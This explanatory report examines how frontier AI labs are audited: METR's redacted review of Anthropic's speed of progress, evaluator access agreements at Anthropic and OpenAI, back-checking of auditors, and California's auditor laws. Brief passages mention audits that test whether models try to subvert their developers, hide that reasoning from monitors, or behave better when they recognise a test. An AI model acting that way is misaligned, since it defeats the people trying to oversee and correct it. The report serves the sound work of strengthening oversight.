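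Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

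When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR worked from records and interviews, and it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

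METR disclosed an unusual amount about its own work. The details in this table come from METR's report, Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| What a reader needs | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether progress had sped up, how much of this was due to AI, and what might slow it down |
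| Dates | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Staff | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people |
| Access | Benchmark scores for internal models, data on training, headcount and AI use, staff surveys and about 15 interviews; Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive |
| Computing budget | Free tokens from Anthropic, which METR used mostly to analyse data |
| Dropped work | A check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety |
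| Failed attempts and changes of mind | METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail |
| Redactions | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Payment and conflicts | No payment; one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague reviewed that person's work |
| Developer's rights | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether this affected important findings |

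These figures imply that METR spent about 27 person-weeks (two and a half people for 11 weeks), or 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. That is more than four times the 240 hours that could fit the description of an AAL-1 audit. The total doesn't show how METR divided the time between interviews, data analysis and writing.

The dropped check is harder to interpret. Anthropic cancelled it midway, before METR reached a conclusion about how the company divided its compute, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding. But a company presumably knows roughly how it uses its compute and could guess what an auditor would conclude. Readers know from the disclosure that METR hasn't verified the split, but it gives them no reason to assume the worst.

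METR's account of its process also has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that this table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. However, it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so readers can tell roughly what was withheld but not always how much.

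### What readers lose

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic then redacted. The remaining evidence supports METR's conclusion less well than the full report presumably did. A reader who had only the AECI analysis could reasonably believe that progress was 1.1 times as fast as before, or nearly three times as fast.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that progress is equally likely to have doubled in speed or barely changed. If the public evidence is twice as likely under a doubling, the reader should be about 67% confident that the speed has doubled. If the hidden evidence is five times as likely under a doubling, adding it should raise that confidence to about 91%. But only METR and Anthropic have seen the hidden evidence, so a reader who suspects that METR misjudged it should settle somewhere between 67% and 91%.

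METR could have misjudged the evidence even if it is completely honest. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. The METR team was not unanimous on the main conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The report therefore falls well short of Ajeya Cotra's standard, under which readers would see enough evidence to form their own view.

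The redactions may also make the public evidence unrepresentative. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That information probably includes the best evidence of what is making Anthropic faster, so the published case for acceleration may look weaker than the one METR saw. Mowshowitz reads the report this way. But Anthropic also redacted details of possible bottlenecks, some of which might have suggested slower progress, so outsiders can't tell whether the redactions make the case for acceleration look weaker or stronger overall.

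Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended Anthropic's redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

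The second reason is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if rapid progress is dangerous, a report that sped up every other developer would do harm. But this argument applies to almost any good explanation of the speed-up. A growth rate gives competitors less to copy than a description of the method behind it, although even a rate could reveal which line of research is working. Without seeing the redacted text, outsiders can't tell how much of it would have helped other developers speed up and how much was only commercially valuable.

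Redactions don't always withhold this much from readers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was able to tell readers that the report noted every redaction important to its conclusions. An auditor can also examine the redactions in a developer's own report. METR had read the complete version of Anthropic's report, so its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

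Someone else would have to read the full text of the November assessment. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have liked fewer redactions, and suggests that Congress subpoena the report. METR can criticise the redactions but notes that doing so could affect its future access to companies.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The study of Anthropic's research began before the company set up its programme of embedded evaluators, and McCandlish described the two as separate. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

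Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a substitute for full publication. Some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
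|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Nearly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that.

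In the top tier, Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly judge whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, so the evidence lost from that report doesn't show how much would be lost under the new terms. A category such as "training information" could still remove a lot.

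Contract terms don't reliably predict how much of an audit readers will see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under the strictest terms, including a possible veto, but had nothing withheld. The November team faced no such veto, yet had most of its best evidence withheld. This is probably because the teams had different levels of access. A team that reads one internal document learns few secrets that a developer would want to remove, while a team with months of internal data may find that nearly everything important is confidential. Better access could therefore make an audit's conclusion more reliable but its report harder to check.

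In negotiations over the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access.

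Security specialists disagreed about how much the new arrangement could achieve. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while something else went unreviewed. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

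Both can be right, since six people with deep access will probably find things that outsiders would miss but will still see only a small part of the company. Krell's objection is a good reason for METR to disclose what it didn't have time to read, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but thinks the agreements do not meet Altman's stronger pledge, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. He still welcomes the agreements, because the four organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to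 invite them.

OpenAI's agreements give each assessor access to some of its internal resources, depending on what the evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished models and conversations with the researchers responsible. Under Anthropic's top tier, by contrast, METR's team can see what Anthropic's risk staff see, apart from listed exceptions.

OpenAI's approach can work well for a specific question. It also makes it easier for the company to keep secrets that have no bearing on the assessment, which is a reasonable aim. It is less suited to an open-ended search, because auditors can't request documents they don't know exist.

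Apollo's agreement is the most informative about publication. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports that describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

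The agreement protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. OpenAI could not use it to remove a statement that training had rewarded subversion merely because the statement was embarrassing. But OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the training records behind the statement if they were confidential, as most training records are. Readers might then see the statement without the records that support it, which would put them in the same position as readers of METR's November report.

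METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can set its own priorities and choose its searches and experiments, within the agreed access and resources, and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Because the assessment covers only that run, a clean result would be little evidence about OpenAI's other models. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Transluce has promised to list the access that OpenAI refused, which would help readers judge the limits of its pilot. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

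OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. Unlike an auditor's conclusion, published data let other people do their own analysis.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, which raised doubts about how freely its staff can talk to auditors. Two of them linked their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cited breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Both accounts could describe the same conversations, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. To decide who was right, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, whether the evaluators were entitled to hear it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

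OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing such rules. A developer that could not stop leaks would probably let evaluators see less. But employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may say nothing to be safe, which would explain why Mikita Balesni, one of the two, described his former colleagues as afraid to speak. Clear written permission would help. Anthropic says its staff can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the listed exceptions. Auditors could also state in their reports who chose the interviewees and whether managers were present.

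Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. However, when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm what an employee said in private, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard and may be able to work out who said it.

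## Inspecting the auditors

Readers who can't see an auditor's evidence might still trust its conclusion if someone else had inspected the work. An inspector would need the auditor's records and, ideally, access to the model to repeat some of the tests. Regulators inspect auditors in accounting, and researchers have tested such inspections in pollution control, but AI auditing has no such system yet.

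### How a back-check works

In a back-check, a second party repeats part of an auditor's work to see whether the results hold. For an AI audit with 2,000 reported runs, it could work like this:

1. The auditor hands over a complete list of its runs and publishes the list's hash, so that it can't change the list later.
2. The inspector draws a random sample from the list. If it uses public random numbers, such as the results of a later lottery draw, neither side can influence the choice.
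3. The inspector repeats those runs with the same model version, prompts, tools and limits, and scores them without looking at the original scores.
4. It compares the two sets of results and asks the auditor to explain any differences.
5. If the explanation is poor, the auditor faces a penalty set in advance, such as a public correction, a smaller fee or the loss of future work.

Suppose the auditor invented a fraction *f* of the runs, and checking an invented run always exposes it. The chance that *n* random checks expose at least one is

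1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the auditor invented 5% of the runs, 60 checks will expose at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Smaller frauds are much harder to catch:

| Share of runs invented | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

Sixty back-checks work about as well for an audit of 2 million runs as for one of 2,000, so back-checking takes a smaller share of the total effort as audits grow.

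But repeating an invented run won't always expose it. Suppose the auditor made up 100 refusals by a model that refuses 90% of the time. A repeat of an invented run would match the reported result nine times out of ten. Sixty checks would then have only about a 26% chance of contradicting an invented run, and the inspector would need about 600 to reach 95%. The inspector would do better to ask the developer whether its servers recorded the 60 runs. Repeats are more useful for finding honest mistakes, such as a scoring error or a test of the wrong version.

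The penalty also has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose an auditor could save $100,000 by not reading its transcripts. If the inspector checks one audit in five and would notice the problem 95% of the time, the auditor has a 19% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed about $526,000 to make cheating unprofitable. That is close to the full price of an AAL-1 audit. If the inspector checked every audit, a penalty of about $105,000 would be enough. Both figures are far below the hundreds of millions of dollars in liability needed in the earlier model of hidden effort, because an inspector can notice poor work before anyone is harmed.

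### Why AI tests are hard to repeat

A model's answers vary between attempts, so even an honest auditor's results will rarely match a repeat exactly. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, two attempts will have different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An inspector who repeated 60 such runs should expect about 11 mismatches.

The inspector can compare totals instead. If the success rate is 10%, 60 repeats should produce about six successes, and any total from two to 11 would be normal. However, if the auditor reported 10% when the true rate was 15%, the repeats would produce about nine successes, which is within that range, so the inspector would probably not notice the difference. With 600 repeats, the inspector would expect 46 to 74 successes if the report were right, but would see about 90.

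Whether 600 repeats are affordable depends on the test. AISI's cyber runs cost $10 each on average, so 600 would cost $6,000. Epoch's mathematics runs cost at least $545 each when they hit the limit, so 600 such runs would cost more than $300,000.

The inspector also needs the model that the auditor tested, but developers often withdraw old versions or change them without renaming them. A developer could agree to preserve the exact system for a year or two. The inspector would need its own permission to use it, because the auditor's access normally ends with the contract. Developers may be reluctant to give another organisation a version without safeguards, since each additional user makes a leak more likely.

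Human red-teaming is even harder to repeat. An inspector can resend a tester's first message, but the model's reply may differ, and by the fifth message the tester's original words may no longer fit the conversation. The inspector could at least read a random sample of the transcripts and score them again. This doesn't require access to the model, and it would show whether the auditor had overlooked or misjudged anything in them.

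These checks cover only what the auditor chose to do, so they can't make up for gaps in its coverage. For open-ended testing, an inspector could give a second team the same access for a week and let it search in its own way. If the new team quickly found a serious problem, readers would have good reason to doubt the original search. The value of a second clean result would depend on how well the new team had searched. Planted flaws would give the inspector a known answer to compare with, provided they resembled natural ones.

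### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that back-checks can improve third-party audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but about 59% did.

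The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
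- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the agency.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between plants, but the experiment changed only how auditors worked, not the limits. Plants presumably had more reason to obey the limits once the regulator was likely to receive accurate readings. The state's pollution control board began changing its rules to make audits more independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes.

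The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the back-checks, because no group of plants had back-checks without the other changes. The auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer fire them, or because the fee now covered a proper measurement. Comparing the two years wouldn't isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus, which started in the second year, because by then the auditors had also had a year to learn how the back-checks worked. To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, the researchers would have needed eight groups of about 59 plants each, which might have been too few plants per group to detect the differences.

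This may not matter much to a government that could adopt the whole package. It matters more in AI, where random assignment is hard because so few auditors are qualified. If random assignment caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, adding back-checks to the current AI auditing system might achieve little.

Pollution readings are also much easier to check than AI safety findings. The dust in a chimney can be measured against a legal limit, and an inspector can repeat the measurement in the same place with the same instrument. Readings vary from day to day, but if an auditor keeps reporting figures just under the limit and the inspector keeps finding figures well above it, the auditor is probably misreporting. There is no agreed unit or limit for how likely a model is to deceive its developer.

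Auditors of AI systems may also fail in a different way. In Gujarat, auditors reported false results for a simple measurement. An AI auditor is more likely to search too narrowly and report the results truthfully, and a back-check that repeats the same search would confirm them. In both fields, inspectors may see better behaviour than usual, since a plant manager can turn on the filters when a visitor arrives and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

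### How the PCAOB inspects accounting firms

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects auditors on a much larger scale. It inspects US accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value.

The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it reviews because they seem risky, for example when the client's accounts are complicated. It chooses others at random so that firms can't predict which audits it will review. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers on a few difficult areas, such as how a client counted its revenue, and question the team that did the work, but they don't redo the audit.

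They then consider whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. If the evidence fell seriously short, the audit goes into Part I.A of the published inspection report. The PCAOB (2026) listed three of 64 Deloitte audits as deficient, but cautioned that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

An inspector of AI audits could usefully ask the same question about a clean result, because it could then criticise a weak search without having to find a flaw in the model. But accounting inspectors can compare an audit file with detailed professional standards, while AI auditors have no agreed standard for how many attempts or what kind of elicitation is enough. Two inspectors could therefore read the same file and reasonably disagree about whether the search was adequate.

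The Big Four's deficiency rates have changed a lot. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports the figures up to 2024, and Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* reports the latest.

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
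| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Because the PCAOB deliberately picks risky audits, these percentages can't be applied to all audits. A rise could mean that auditors got worse, or that inspectors chose harder cases or became stricter, and a fall is just as ambiguous. When the rate fell in 2024, the PCAOB credited its own efforts to improve audits.

The drop in deficient audits in 2025 has made some people suspicious. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 out of 64 to three, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a large improvement by chance at 1 in 6,000. That calculation assumes the audits were randomly selected, which they weren't, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation.

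The post suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge a draft inspection report before publication, and the board can remove findings. The final reports on the Big Four were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. According to the post, this may be a sign that some firms successfully objected. The post describes this as speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential and the audits may really have improved.

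Other figures are inconclusive. The PCAOB's fines fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Either a weaker regulator or better audits could explain the drop. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of audit regulators around the world, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025. The share fell for the Big Four in the US over the same period, but regulators in different countries choose and judge audits differently.

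Better evidence on whether inspection works comes from comparing auditors who face it with similar ones who don't. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms, even though those firms audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. He found no such differences in the period before inspections began. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but this is reasonable evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

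The PCAOB publishes its inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). In March 2026 it released the withheld part of one firm's earlier report because the firm had missed this deadline. The threat of publication gives firms a good reason to fix their problems, but clients may rely on a firm for a year without knowing its controls are poor. An AI inspector might need a much shorter deadline, since a developer could release several models in 12 months.

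### What laboratory accreditation checks

Accreditation is a judgement that an organisation is competent to do a certain kind of work. Testing laboratories around the world use the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors visit the laboratory, examine its equipment and records, and watch its staff perform tests. They accredit it only for particular methods, so a laboratory accredited for measuring lead in water can't claim accreditation for measuring bacteria in food.

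Laboratories must also show that they can correctly analyze samples whose contents someone else already knows. In the United States, medical laboratories receive five such samples three times a year for many of the tests they offer, and usually have to get at least 80% right. A laboratory that repeatedly fails on a particular test may have to stop offering it. Staff must treat these samples like patients' samples, but they generally know which ones they are and may take extra care with them.

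Examiners could test AI auditors in a similar way, using models with planted flaws. An organisation might pass in biology but fail in cybersecurity, so separate results for each field would help developers and regulators assign work. The examiners would need new flaws each time, because auditors would soon learn to recognise the old ones.

Accreditation shows what an auditor can do, but little about what it did in a particular audit. It could confirm that SecureBio has the right biologists, for example, but not that four days with GPT-6 Astra were enough. Someone would still have to inspect individual audits.

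### The proposal for an "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues recommend both accrediting and inspecting AI auditors. The accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for different specialities. Policymakers would also set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could discipline auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The non-profit would remain outside the government so that it could change its methods as quickly as AI companies change theirs.

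They don't think everyone should wait for that body, and their first recommendation is for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of how many audits take place and how good they are, and to publish the results. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality. Both ideas would be cheap, but they rely on auditors and developers volunteering confidential records, which only an official inspector could demand.

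The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The clearinghouse would have a lot of influence over evaluators because it could stop paying those whose work was poor. But it would be judging evaluators it had chosen to fund, and might not want to admit that it had chosen badly. It would be safer for a separate organisation to do the back-checks.

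Cost is a serious objection while there are so few audits. An inspection body with 20 specialists at $250,000 each would spend $5 million a year on staff. That would be $100,000 per audit if it covered 50 audits a year, but $500,000 if it covered only ten, about as much as an AAL-1 audit itself. The PCAOB avoids depending on the firms it inspects by charging listed companies and brokers a compulsory fee, and an AI inspector could charge all large developers the same way.

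Finding the 20 specialists might be harder than paying them. If a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation and the inspector hires 20 of them, auditors could lose more than one in 20 of their staff. The work also requires a wide range of skills. Guidelines for policymakers by Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and recommend that audits also look at the incentives inside AI companies. In such a small field, many inspectors would judge former colleagues or future employers. Hiring retired auditors and academics could help, as could checking only a sample of audits, but some work would probably have to wait until the field had grown.

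An inspector can also come under the influence of the industry or of politicians. The PCAOB is a non-profit whose standards need government approval, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AI, yet a new administration replaced most of its board. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, have begun reporting informally to a White House office. An inspector would have some protection if its board members had fixed terms, its budget were guaranteed, and it had to publish any finding it dropped after an auditor objected, along with its reasons.

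Finally, inspection could encourage box-ticking. If inspectors mainly read files, auditors will put more effort into the files and less into the search. O'Shaughnessy also told Jefferson Public Radio that when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, assessors may find it harder to get a company's support for deeper changes. Inspectors could reduce the problem by questioning auditors about their choices or bringing in a second team, instead of going through a checklist. But the inspectors' judgements would then be harder for auditors to predict, and auditors would be more likely to contest them.

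### What current rules require

Most official rules on AI audits cover whether an audit takes place and whether the auditor is independent. Few assign anyone to check how hard the auditor searched.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for adequate time, staff and compute, but leaves much of the checking to the developer and the evaluator. However, the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model for this purpose. The Commission could use this power to repeat some of an auditor's tests, although the Act grants it for checking on developers.

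The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that President Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police". New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, mainly concerns developers' safety plans and incident reports. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing mandatory under federal law. Members of both parties support it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, has called for a committee vote.

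California has gone furthest in regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains them in detail. Neither law requires developers to be audited, though CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* might suggest otherwise.

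AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law unless they are registered. Registered auditors can't audit their own earlier work or take on a job if a financial or business interest could reasonably affect their objectivity. They also can't use anyone on an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for what is being audited. They must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations in their reports and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

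Those documents would be useful to an inspector, though the developer may have deleted the model by the time of an inspection. But the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. The state can investigate alleged violations and remove an auditor from the register, and members of the public can report misconduct. Complaints are a reasonable way to uncover conflicts of interest, but usually only an employee of the auditor or the developer would know that the auditor had barely searched. Random inspections would not depend on such an employee coming forward.

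SB 813 adds a voluntary tier for "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate their expertise to the state. They must report each year on their methods, their governance and any funding that could affect their independence. None of the requirements Mondaq lists for the two laws sets a minimum for hours, compute or attempts, or requires their disclosure. However, the state still has to write the detailed criteria, which are due by May 2027.

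SB 813 gives developers some reason to hire these organisations. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider the fact that the developer had an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Unless courts look at the quality of the search, a light audit could help a developer almost as much as a thorough one. The law also lets developers reuse earlier audits that met similar requirements, after a check for gaps. This avoids repetition, but the developer may have changed the system since the earlier audit.

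Newsom also asked a group of experts how to strengthen these laws. The group included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The resulting recommendations, which the state published in November 2026, would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and the state would set the minimum standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

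Several of the recommendations would make it easier to check an auditor's effort. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise. State officials might also assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, and having the state assign them would relieve some of that pressure.

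California's proposal would also require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If such a rule had covered METR's November assessment of Anthropic, regulators could have judged whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion, provided they had staff who could understand it. Findings alone might not show how the auditor had searched, so regulators would also need the auditor's logs and access to the model to do a proper back-check.

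One recommendation could work against the others. The state would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors and use it to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If the surcharge is a percentage of the fee, a longer audit will also raise the surcharge, which gives the developer another small reason to ask for a short one. A fixed charge per developer would avoid this.

The recommendations aren't binding unless California's legislature turns them into law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
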